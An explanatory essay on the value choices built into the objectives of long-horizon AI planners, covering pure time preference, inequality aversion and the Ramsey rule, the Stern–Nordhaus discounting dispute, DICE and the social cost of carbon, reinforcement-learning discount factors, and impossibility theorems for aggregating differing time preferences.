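# Value choices about time, people and harm in the objectives of long-horizon AI planners

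## What the objective of a long-horizon planner contains

A long-horizon planner is a system that chooses actions now by comparing their consequences over years, decades or longer. It compares them using an objective function, a formula or learned score that it tries to maximize. Some of the inputs are forecasts, such as how much a sea wall will cost and how many floods it will stop. The objective also reflects decisions about whether a flood in 2120 matters as much as one next year, and whether a saving for a rich city makes up for a loss in a poor one. Such a decision is a value choice, which no observation could settle because it expresses what matters or how much.

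Economists who model climate change have been putting numbers on these choices since the early 1990s. They could hardly avoid it, because carbon dioxide goes on doing damage long after its release and the people who pay for cutting emissions are mostly not the people who benefit. Their models are simple, well-documented planners, and AI researchers have begun to attach learning systems to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such case, RICE-N, in which each region of the world is a learning agent whose reward is the utility of consumption per person, a standard formula in economics. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) discusses "long-term planning agents" that would plan over extended periods far better than people can, and supports Cohen and colleagues' argument that nobody should ever build them.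 "Long-horizon planner" is a broader term that includes systems that already exist.

### Written, trained and inferred objectives

The simplest way for an AI system to get an objective is for its designers to write one. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) connected seven search and control systems, one of them a language model acting step by step, to a large computer simulation of energy, land, water, climate and the economy. Each system set a global carbon price for seven five-year periods between 2025 and 2060. The score for each period adds up four weighted penalties: the square of warming above 1.5°C (0.40), policy cost (0.30), inequality (0.15) and jumps in the electricity price (0.15). The total is a plain sum over the periods, so a given amount of excess warming adds the same penalty in 2060 as in 2030. Because the designers state the weights, anyone can read them and object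 to them.

The weights affect how policies rank. A carbon price of zero scored −0.85, better than the language model's best attempts, which typically scored about −1.05, even though the model reached the study's 2°C target in six runs out of ten and the zero price never did. The authors report faults in the recorded temperatures, so the exact ranking is unreliable. The labels also need checking against the formulas. The "equity" penalty is a Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, applied to emissions per person in five world regions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not measure who bears the costs of the policy. A carbon price could improve this score while most of its costs fell on the poor.

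The same study contains a number with a more obscure origin. One of the seven systems learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a reward function, the score it receives at each step. The usual aim, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets it out, is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is the number by which value is multiplied for each step of delay. Zhang and colleagues trained this system with γ = 0.99, although the score on which they compared all seven has no discounting. They list the figure among the training settings and offer no argument for it. It is also the preset value in Stable-Baselines3, a software library of ready-made learning algorithms. To inherit a value here can mean to inherit an unexamined default: γ has several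 jobs in training, some of them purely technical, and nobody need have decided that later outcomes count for less. Over seven steps the effect is slight, since the last period still gets 94% of the weight of the first. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had their agents plan year by year from 2015 to 2300. On a run that long, 0.99 would leave the final year with about 6%.

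When a system is trained on human judgements, nobody writes its objective directly. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The system inherits whatever balance the judges happened to strike. The method used to fit the reward model also brings in a choice about how to combine different people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 out of 100 judges slightly prefer answer A, the other 40 strongly prefer B, and each picks the one they like better. A wins because these choices don't record how strongly each judge prefers an answer, though a sum of everyone's utilities might well have favoured B.

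An objective can also be something that observers infer from a system's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and made language models choose between them two at a time, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random spread, so that the utilities predicted the choices as well as possible. These utilities summarise behaviour, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing them with the reward model used in training. They also suggest that such utilities may neither purely mirror the training data nor follow simple rewards. The word "inherit" therefore applies most loosely here. The pattern presumably comes from somewhere in the data or the training, but the fit alone does not show where.

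### Serving the operator or serving everyone affected

However a planner's objective came about, it determines whose interests the planner takes into account. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation model built to maximise engagement on a social network succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply, and the developer learns of this and carries on. The model is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it harmed people who had no say. When a planner looks a century ahead, many of the people it could harm in this way are not yet born.

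Korinek and Balwit's benchmark for the social case is the social welfare function, which scores each possible outcome for society as a whole. They are cautious about it because a complete function presupposes that society can rank every pair of outcomes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general procedure short of dictatorship will reliably turn individual rankings into a consistent social one. As a fallback, they propose holding AI systems to the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. Climate economists have mostly used a complete function despite this problem.

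### The welfare sum

Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, write that function in a form general enough to cover most of the models in use:

W = Σₛ Σₜ Σᵢ pₛ · U(cₛₜᵢ) · (1 + δ)⁻ᵗ

The term cₛₜᵢ is the consumption of person i in year t if state of the world s occurs. U converts that consumption into utility, a measure of wellbeing. The factor pₛ weights each state by its probability, and the last factor reduces utility more the later it comes. The three summation signs add the results over people, years and states. The value choices lie in how the objective treats time, people and harm.

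The pure time preference, δ, is the annual rate at which the objective discounts wellbeing solely because it occurs later. At δ = 0, a year of wellbeing has the same weight whenever somebody lives it. At 1%, wellbeing a hundred years away keeps 37% of its weight, and at 3% it keeps about 5%.

People enter through the shape of U. The usual choice is

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η), or ln c when η = 1

where η, the inequality parameter, governs how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With η = 0 a dollar counts the same for everyone. With η = 1 equal percentages count equally, so that, in an example from Zito Guerriero and colleagues, a $10 loss to someone living on $100 weighs as much as a $1,000 loss to someone living on $10,000. At η = 2 a single dollar lost by the poorer of these two would count 10,000 times as much as one lost by the richer. As η grows without limit,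 only the worst-off person matters.

The same parameter, η, also affects how the objective treats time and risk. If later generations will be richer, an extra dollar benefits them less, which gives the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. Here r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit or cost is marked down, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. A higher η also gives disasters extra weight, because people are poorer in bad outcomes than in good ones. A modeller who raises η out of concern for today's poor therefore also discounts damage to a richer future more heavily, and these two changes have opposing effects on climate policy.

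Many modellers avoid the conflict, perhaps without noticing, by putting average consumption into U instead of each person's own. Zito Guerriero and colleagues observe that this treats differences among people alive at the same time as if η were zero, while still applying η between generations. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) similarly criticises models that measure welfare by discounted world output, which ignores how welfare is distributed among the living. Biswas and colleagues gave their agents two rewards, one of which, total world output, also ignores this distribution, although they examined the inequality of the results separately. Leaving out equity weights, the multipliers that make a poor person's dollar count for more, is also a value choice, even though it looks neutral.

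Harm enters the sum through c, so a flood or a heatwave counts only if a modeller expresses its damage as lost consumption. Deaths and extinct species have no market price, unlike a failed harvest, and any harm the modeller leaves out is valued at zero. One common method values deaths by what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. Rich people will pay more, so one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, according to a calculation that Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite.

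### DICE and the social cost of carbon

An integrated assessment model is a joint computer model of the economy and the climate, used to compare policies. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the 2016 version, which has two decisions for every five years of model time: how much of output to consume and how far to cut emissions. Output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces later output by an amount set by an equation called the damage function. The program searches for the path of decisions with the highest welfare. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) define welfare in the current version, DICE-2023, as the discounted sum over time of population multiplied by the utility of average consumption.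 They call pure time preference and the inequality parameter "central normative parameters". In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector to DICE-2023 to study how AI investment affects emissions.

The most widely used product of these models is the social cost of carbon, the present money value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation in four steps. Projections of population and income give a path of emissions; a climate model turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels; damage functions put a money value on the effects; and discounting converts all the future damage into a single present value. Modellers run these steps with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide and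 compare the results. Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 a ton for 2020 under current policies. A measure is worth taking in cost-benefit terms if it avoids a ton of emissions for less than the social cost of carbon. By 2022 the US government had used such figures in more than 60 major regulations.

### Value choices, uncertain facts and mixtures

Much of what goes into this calculation, including the growth rate g, is uncertain but not a matter of values. Ye and colleagues consider one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, with income per person growing 2.1% a year late in the century, and another in which AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. With η = 1, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate two percentage points higher in the second future. People who disagree about which future is coming may hold the same values,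 and their disagreement can eventually be settled by observing growth, whereas a disagreement about δ or η cannot be settled by waiting.

Other settings mix fact and value in proportions that can't be seen from the number alone. DICE-2023 puts the damage from 3°C of warming at 3.1% of world output. According to Barrage and Nordhaus, 1.6 percentage points of this come from a synthesis of published studies, 1.0 from a study of tipping points and 0.5 from a "judgmental adjustment" for impacts that the other sources leave out. The studies generally omit effects such as biodiversity loss and social unrest, so the adjustment is partly a guess about how large the missing effects are and partly a decision about what a lost species is worth.

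Even δ can include a forecast. The British government's 2006 review of climate economics, led by Nicholas Stern, used 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that there will be no later people. Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain that this rate corresponds to a 9.5% chance of human extinction within a century. Somebody else might choose 0.1% because they care very slightly less about the later people who do exist, and the two resulting planners would behave identically.

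### Spending 1 now to save 20 in a century

A single decision is enough to show what the discount rate can do. A planner can spend 1 unit of consumption today and thereby prevent a certain loss of 20 units in exactly 100 years. Nobody disputes either number. The present value of the prevented loss is

20 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

which comes to about 4.5 at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, 1.04 at 3% and 0.02 at 7%. At the lowest rate the spending is an obvious bargain, at 3% it barely pays, and at 7% it wastes nearly the whole unit. The verdict turns at about 3.04%. Which rate is right has been in dispute for decades, but the facts of the case are the same at all of them.

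Different value choices can also produce the same r. With growth of 2% a year, r is 3% if δ = 1% and η = 1, and also if δ = 0 and η = 1.5. The first pair discounts later people's wellbeing because it is later, while the second discounts only because later people will be richer. If growth stopped, the prevented loss would be worth about 7.4 under the first pair and the full 20 under the second.

A reinforcement-learning planner can decide the same case differently depending on the length of its time step. With yearly steps, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1% a year, so preventing the loss is worth 7.3 units and the planner spends the one unit needed. With monthly steps, the same factor is equivalent to nearly 13% a year, so preventing the loss is worth only about 0.0001 units and the planner lets it happen.

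## Arguments for and against counting later people less

### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The conclusion in the century-long case depended on the discount rate, r. The Ramsey rule splits r into two parts, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other. The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in a 1928 paper how much of its income a nation should save. The formula does not appear in that paper, according to an overview by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Economists later derived it from Ramsey's model.

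Suppose a planner can give up a small amount k of consumption today so that people t years from now can consume 1 unit more. Consumption per person is c₀ today and cₜ later. With the utility function given earlier, an extra unit adds c₀^(−η) to the utility of someone living today and cₜ^(−η) to that of someone living later. Pure time preference marks the later gain down by e^(−δt), so the planner breaks even when

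k · c₀^(−η) = e^(−δt) · cₜ^(−η)

If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then cₜ = c₀ · e^(gt). The c₀ cancels, leaving

k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The yearly markdown is therefore r = δ + ηg. Only the first term gives a later person's wellbeing less weight.

### The gap between Stern and Nordhaus

The Stern Review of 2006 used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and average growth of 1.3% a year, which gives r = 1.4%. It recommended strong, early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus replied in 2007 with δ = 1.5% and a baseline discount rate of 5.5%, and argued for a more gradual policy. *Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, lists η = 2 and growth of 2% for Nordhaus's 2008 work, and with those values the rule gives 5.5%.

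Of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, ηg contributes 2.7 and δ only 1.4. Accounts of the dispute often concentrate on δ, as *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon* (de Ávila Peres, 2024) does. Mixing the two sets of parameters shows how much this split matters in the earlier case, where spending 1 unit now prevents a loss of 20 units in a century.

| Parameters | δ | η | g | r | Value today of the 20 units |
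|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Stern's η and g, Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| Nordhaus's η and g, Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.09 |

Changing δ alone never reverses the decision here, but changing η and g together always does. Some of the difference comes from growth forecasts rather than ethics. If Stern had expected growth of 2%, the Review's discount rate would have been 2.1%.

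The gap had a different source before 2007. When the Review appeared, Dasgupta (2006) attributed its ethical difference from Nordhaus's model to δ. Nordhaus had been using a δ that started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years, with the same η as Stern. He then halved the starting δ to 1.5% and doubled η. At 2% growth, this raised the discount rate only from 5% to 5.5%. That makes sense if he was aiming to match market returns, which is how the Cato Institute overview explains the 1.5%. But if growth stopped, the same change would halve the rate from 3% to 1.5%.

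Because the discount rate depends so heavily on η, its value needs its own defence. Greaves describes a "leaky bucket" thought experiment, in which a planner moves money from a richer person to a poorer one and some is lost on the way. If one has £50,000 and the other £20,000, someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% is committed to η = 1. At η = 2, the acceptable loss rises to 84%. Another approach infers η from tax policy, assuming that governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Stern used this approach in 1977 and found that British taxes implied a value of 1.97, about twice the figure in his later Review.

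In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) observes that applying an η of 2 to all public policy would also call for enormous transfers from today's rich to today's poor. Economists who use such a high η to excuse the present from helping a richer future are rarely eager to make those transfers.

### Impartiality between generations

Ramsey thought that discounting later wellbeing was "ethically indefensible" and came merely from "weakness of the imagination". It is hard to see how the year in which a headache is cured could change how much good the cure does. Many philosophers treat the view that later wellbeing counts equally as close to self-evident, but Greaves also sets out two arguments for it.

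One argument against discounting uses the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and would make no difference to anyone else. Under this principle, it is better for her to live in the next century. But a planner that discounts wellbeing by 1% a year (δ = 1%) would favour the earlier life unless the one a century later contained about 2.7 times as much wellbeing.

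The other argument concerns how δ treats the past. If δ applies to the past as well as the future, a death in 1900 was worse than the same death today, which hardly anyone believes. If it applies only to the future, judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because the two together are worth only 0.8 times as much to him as the one. By Wednesday he values both days equally and regrets the choice, as he could have predicted. Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan that one will later try to reverse, because Ben changes his mind only when it is too late to act.

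Derek Parfit objects to time preference with a case in which we could prevent, for the same cost, either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200. Nothing seems to favour preventing the first, but at δ = 1.5% per year the later catastrophe must be 4.4 times as bad to get equal weight. Tarsney extends the case by pointing out that, at any constant positive rate, a planner would save one person's limb in a century rather than a thousand lives if those lives were far enough in the future.

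The best reply is that morality permits some partiality. Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and governments put their citizens first. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn, whom the Cato Institute overview quotes, conclude that people may give decreasing weight to increasingly distant descendants. Parfit and others answered that this confuses value with obligation, since future wellbeing can be just as valuable as ours without our being obliged to maximise the total.

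Partiality also implies a different pattern of weights from a constant discount rate. If people now alive may favour themselves over everyone not yet born, the weight should fall over the next 90 or 100 years, as the present population dies, and then stay level. With δ = 1.5% it keeps falling, so someone living 200 years from now gets less than a quarter of the weight of someone living 100 years from now, although both are strangers to everybody alive today.

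Tarsney adds that partiality is a better excuse for not helping than for doing harm. One country may have no duty to send another famine relief, but it does have a duty not to cause a famine there. Similarly, a government that declines to build a sea wall against a natural flood can perhaps argue that its own citizens come first, but that argument is much weaker if its emissions caused the flood. Using a single δ treats the two cases alike.

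### How much the present would have to give up

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow worried about the consequences of setting δ to zero. Because investment compounds, almost any sacrifice now will eventually produce more wellbeing than it takes away. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking conditions, the present generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income.

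A very simple economy shows where such numbers come from. Let capital earn a constant return R, and let people save a fraction s of their income, so that consumption grows at g = sR. On the best path the Ramsey rate equals the return, R = δ + ηg, and therefore

s = (1 − δ/R) / η

With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, people save two thirds of their income. With η = 1, they save all of it for ever, so nobody ever consumes any of it. Pure time preference is a rather weak remedy for such high saving. If R is 5% and η stays at 1.5, raising δ to 1.5% still leaves people saving 47% of their income, while keeping δ at zero and raising η to 3 reduces saving to a third. Greaves reports that several economists took Arrow's result as a reason to choose a higher η and left δ at zero.

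Koopmans pointed out that, without discounting, the total wellbeing in each of two endless futures may be infinite, in which case the planner cannot use the totals to rank them. A positive δ keeps the totals finite if wellbeing at any one time has an upper limit. But Dasgupta replied that any positive δ is enough, however small, and Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose a rate as high as 1.5%.

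The worry about sacrifice arises even if the future is finite, and Greaves thinks it has more force between generations than between rich and poor people alive today. Utilitarians ask the rich to give away most of their money to help the poor, whereas a planner with δ = 0 may require people to give up most of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are.

Tarsney accepts that there must be a limit on how much society sacrifices for later people, but would not express it through δ. An American who gives modestly to charity should still prefer to prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia over one in Belize, though Ethiopia is farther away. Similarly, society can decide how much it will sacrifice and then do as much good as it can with that amount, whenever the good occurs. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, doubts that helping the distant poor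 is comparable to helping future people. Ending extreme poverty might cost the rich little if they acted together, whereas sacrificing for millennia of future people could make the living "slaves to the future".

That is a reason for a firm limit, which a designer can build into the objective by capping what the planner may take from people living now while leaving δ at zero. Such a planner would still prevent the larger catastrophe in Parfit's case, whereas one with a high δ and no cap might prevent the smaller one instead.

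### Extinction and other ways a policy can come to nothing

Stern used a positive δ of 0.1% a year to account for the risk of extinction, which comes to 9.5% a century. This multiplies later people's wellbeing by the probability that they will exist, without treating them as less important. Nordhaus's 1.5% would need another justification, because as an extinction risk it would mean a 78% chance of dying out within a century.

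Mintz-Woo extends the idea to any event from outside the model after which outcomes are equally good or bad whichever policy the planner chose. Extinction is one such event, and a cheap way of removing carbon from the air might be another if it made today's cuts irrelevant. Parfit and Broome had argued that we should allow for the probabilities themselves and not for time. Mintz-Woo replies that a small δ can do this more simply, because nobody then has to put a value on outcomes such as extinction.

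Using a discount rate δ to account for extinction risk works only while the risk is outside the planner's control. According to Tarsney, few risks are. Even the danger from asteroids depends on how fast technology improves, and the risks nobody can influence, such as a nearby supernova, are so improbable that they justify only a negligible rate. The mistake could be serious in a planner whose actions affect human survival. If it treats extinction risk as a fixed δ, its objective will not reward reducing the danger or penalize increasing it. If it instead raises δ whenever the danger grows, it will give the future less weight just when its decisions most affect whether humanity survives.

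### Market rates as an alternative

Nordhaus objected to the Stern Review's whole method. He wrote that the Review took the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and applied its authors' ethics to everyone. Market rates seemed to avoid this problem because they reflect what people actually demand in return for waiting and what money could earn if it were not spent on the climate.

The point about earnings is the stronger of the two, and it does not require valuing later people less. At 5.5% a year, 1 unit invested today grows to 211 units in a century, more than ten times what is needed to compensate people for a loss of 20. But this compensation only happens if somebody keeps the fund intact for a hundred years and then pays it to those who suffer the damage. The Cato Institute overview cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which noted that no safe assets last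 as long as the effects of climate change.

Greaves also distinguishes whether a project is better than consuming the money from whether it is better than another investment. If society saves too little, spending money to prevent a future loss may be better than consuming it now, and investing it elsewhere may be better still. The planner can then use a high return to identify a good use for money, but not to decide how much the people of the next century matter.

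Market interest rates show what people demand in return for waiting, but Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner, and separately J. Paul Kelleher, reply that choosing to use those rates is itself a normative decision, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues report. The fact that lenders accept a certain rate doesn't establish that a government should weigh generations by it. Interest rates reflect choices people make about their own lifetimes, mostly people rich enough to save, and future people have no part in setting them. The data also don't determine a single rate. The Cato overview points out that Nordhaus recently preferred 4.5% and the Biden administration 2%, though both started from the same US Treasury yields.

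A defender of counting later people less can still argue that democratic governments should respect their voters' impatience. Broome answers that doing so disenfranchises future generations. Tarsney calls the argument a shell game because, even if legislators must do what voters want, we still have to ask what voters ought to want.

Still, Nordhaus's complaint about imposed ethics is fair. De Ávila Peres argues that neither side gives reasons the other could be expected to accept. A discount rate taken from markets brings people's self-interest and biases into policy without public deliberation, while one taken from impartial ethics assumes that people outside the political community already count as equal members of it.

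### Averaging over possible rates

A planner might respond to this disagreement by averaging. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but also argued that economists are much less sure which rate to use than they commonly suppose. He had proposed in 1998 that, when the right rate is uncertain, the planner should average the discount factors (the fractions of value that remain after the delay) rather than the rates.

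Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. After 10 years, a unit keeps 0.905 of its value at 1% and 0.508 at 7%. The average is 0.707, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.5%. After 100 years, the fractions are 0.370 and 0.001, and their average of 0.185 corresponds to about 1.7%, because the 7% possibility contributes almost nothing to the average. In the century-long case, the planner values the prevented loss at 3.7 units, compared with 0.4 if it had used the average rate of 4%.

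The arithmetic is right, but the starting point is open to question. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging future values has the opposite effect, making the discount rate rise with time. A unit invested for a century grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 868 at 7%. The average, 435, corresponds to a rate of about 6.3%, compared with about 4.4% at ten years. Greaves explains that neither method follows in general from maximising expected welfare. A planner should therefore return to the welfare sum and work out consumption and utility in each possible future.

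Weitzman later applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists, as if each were an estimate of one true discount rate. That is reasonable where the economists disagree about growth, but some may also disagree about whether later people count for less. On that question, the average is a compromise between moral views, and the weight given to each view has to be justified.

### A planner's own growth forecast

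A planner with δ set to zero can still neglect the future. With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 15%. A loss of 20 units thirty years from now is worth 8.2 units today at the lower rate and 0.3 at the higher. The planner has the same values in both cases, but with 10% growth it expects people to be about 17 times richer in thirty years, and so hardly affected by the loss.

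This could matter a good deal for a planner that forecasts the results of its own actions. If it expects its plans to bring rapid growth, it will give less weight to later harm from those plans. Overconfidence about the benefits would then make the harm look smaller too, even if no one had changed the ethical settings.

Even an accurate growth forecast justifies the higher discount rate only for people who share in the growth. Suppose average consumption rises by 10% a year, but the loss falls on people whose consumption has not risen and is the same as that of the people paying to prevent the loss now. For them g is zero, so the discount rate is zero and the loss counts as the full 20 units. If they consume half as much as the people paying, it counts as about 57. A planner that uses only the average would still count it as 0.3.

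Tarsney uses a similar case to argue that time is a poor stand-in for wealth. One person will live 50 years from now and another 100 years from now, each with half of our present consumption. With η = 1 and no pure time preference, a unit of consumption given to either is worth twice as much as a unit given to us. Expressing this as a yearly discount rate requires −1.4% for the first person and −0.7% for the second, and the rates differ only because the two people live at different dates.

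Some losses do not shrink as people get richer. Wealth cannot easily replace an extinct species or years of healthy life, and people tend to spend more on protecting them as incomes rise. Large changes are a separate problem because the Ramsey rule assumes that the project is too small to affect growth. If severe warming turned growth of 2% a year into a decline of 1%, the discount rate at η = 1.5 would fall from 3% to −1.5%, and later losses would count for more than present ones. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, likewise argues that standard uses of discounting take too little account of the size of the possible damage.

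Tarsney concludes that climate policy should do without discount rates, but the objection is to compressing everything into one yearly number, which the full welfare sum does not do. A planner with enough data could estimate each group's consumption in each possible future and apply U to it directly. It would still need a value for η and a separate account of losses that money cannot compensate for.

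### How far ethical argument can go

The case for a sizeable δ looks weak. An objective can represent the concern behind each of the main reasons for it more accurately by including a probability of extinction, a limit on sacrifice or a special duty to people now alive. Argument can also show that value choices are inconsistent, as when an economist uses η = 2 to discount a richer future but ignores inequality today.

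There is still no agreed limit on sacrifice or agreed value of η, and the disagreement over η is enough to leave the century-long case undecided. With δ at zero and growth of 2% shared by everyone, a planner with η = 1 values the prevented loss at 2.8 units and spends the 1 unit needed to prevent it, while a planner with η = 2 values it at 0.4 units and does not. The decision changes at about η = 1.52, and thoughtful people hold values both above and below that.

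## Theorems on combining people who discount the future differently

Weitzman's method is only one way to average people's views about discounting, and different methods can lead to different plans. Averaging can also lead a planner to make mistakes that no member of the group would make alone.

### Averaging discount factors or averaging values

The simplest method is to average people's one-period discount factors and give the planner the result. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that such a planner may reject a plan that everybody prefers. Suppose one person cares only about the present (γ = 0) and another cares equally about every period (γ = 1). They share whatever the planner provides, which is either 10 units in each of three periods or an uneven plan of 11, 4 and 16. The impatient person prefers the uneven plan because it provides 11 units in the first period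 instead of 10, and the patient person prefers it because it provides 31 in total instead of 30. A planner with the average factor of 0.5 values the steady plan at 17.5 and the uneven one at 17, so it picks the steady plan even though both people prefer the other.

Alternatively, each person can value every plan with their own discount factor, and the planner can add up the values. This respects unanimous preferences, but the planner may later reverse its decision. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8. Ten units today are worth 20 to them together, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 19.5, so the planner takes the 10. If the same choice is a day away, the 10 units are worth 13 and the 15 are worth 13.35, so the planner intends to wait. When the day comes, it adds up the values again and takes the 10. Neither person would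 reverse their decision alone, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15.

The reversal happens for the same reason that the rate falls in Weitzman's average. Constantine's values shrink faster with delay, so Patience has more influence over distant choices. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum gives period t a weight of 1/(1 + t). Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive individuals.

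### An agent that keeps putting off work

A reversal can repeat until the planner ends up with the worst available outcome. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play, with an objective for each. Play gives a reward of 0.5 that day, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Work gives 0.3, with γ = 0.9. The agent scores a whole plan by adding its values under the two objectives.

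| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards, so the agent plays. The next day it faces an identical choice and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans, worth 1.00. A single person who discounts hyperbolically can fail in a similar way, but here each objective is consistent on its own.

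The one day of play also depends on how the agent adds the two objectives together. Pitis's sum gives them equal weight on whatever scale their rewards use. If play had less than 0.6 times the weight of work, the best plan would be to work from the start. Jackson and Yariv describe another common average, which first rescales each person's total so that a steady reward has the same value at any discount factor. On that scale, the best plan begins with four days of play. Both methods treat the objectives equally in some sense, so someone has to choose which one to use.

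### The impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether any method of combining objectives could avoid the problem, and sets these conditions:

- Rational choice under risk: each person, and the planner, ranks gambles without going round in circles. Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better, and tiny changes in probability do not make the ranking jump.
- Dynamic consistency: a plan judged best today is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out.
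- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the planner.
- Two technical conditions: the method must work for any set of individual preferences that are rational and consistent in these senses, and each person's preferences must be able to affect the result.

No method meets all of these conditions if the planner's ranking ignores what has already happened. The proof begins with a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It shows that a planner that chooses rationally under risk and satisfies Pareto indifference must value every plan by a weighted sum of individual values, plus a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took the summing for granted. These two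 conditions therefore require the work-and-play agent to add its two objectives.

Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which persons 1 and 2 will prefer the first plan tomorrow. Today each person discounts that difference by their own factor, so the planner's sum comes to

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. By a result that Pitis proved in 2019, a dynamically consistent planner must also reach today's figure by applying a discount factor of its own, γ\*, to tomorrow's sum:

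γ\*(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two expressions must agree for every pair of plans. If person 1 is indifferent between the plans, D₁ is zero and γ\* must equal γ₂. If person 2 is indifferent, γ\* must equal γ₁. Both equalities can hold only if the two people have the same discount factor, which the technical conditions do not allow the planner to assume.

Economists had found similar conflicts before. According to Heal and Millner (2015), Koopmans showed in 1960 that two plausible conditions on choice over time lead to constant discounting, which allows only one discount factor. One of the conditions, stationarity, means that postponing two plans by the same amount never changes which is better. Jackson and Yariv built on this to prove that a group whose members discount differently cannot combine their preferences in a way that is efficient, consistent over time and not dictatorial. The published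 version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that every non-dictatorial voting method can produce cycles.

Such a cycle appears if we add a third person, with γ = 0.5, and a third plan, 12, 4 and 13, to the earlier choice between the steady plan and 11, 4 and 16. One majority prefers 11, 4 and 16 to the steady plan, another prefers 12, 4 and 13 to 11, 4 and 16, and a third prefers the steady plan to 12, 4 and 13. The most patient and least patient people can together outvote the person whose patience is in between, so that person's preferences do not determine the result.

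"Dictatorial" has a rather mild meaning here. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that always following the person with the median discount factor would be dictatorial by Jackson and Yariv's definition, even though the rule names nobody in advance. One voting procedure that Pakhnin reviews leads to the median. Each person nominates their preferred plan, and the group votes only on those nominations, which excludes most possible compromises.

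### Weights that change over time

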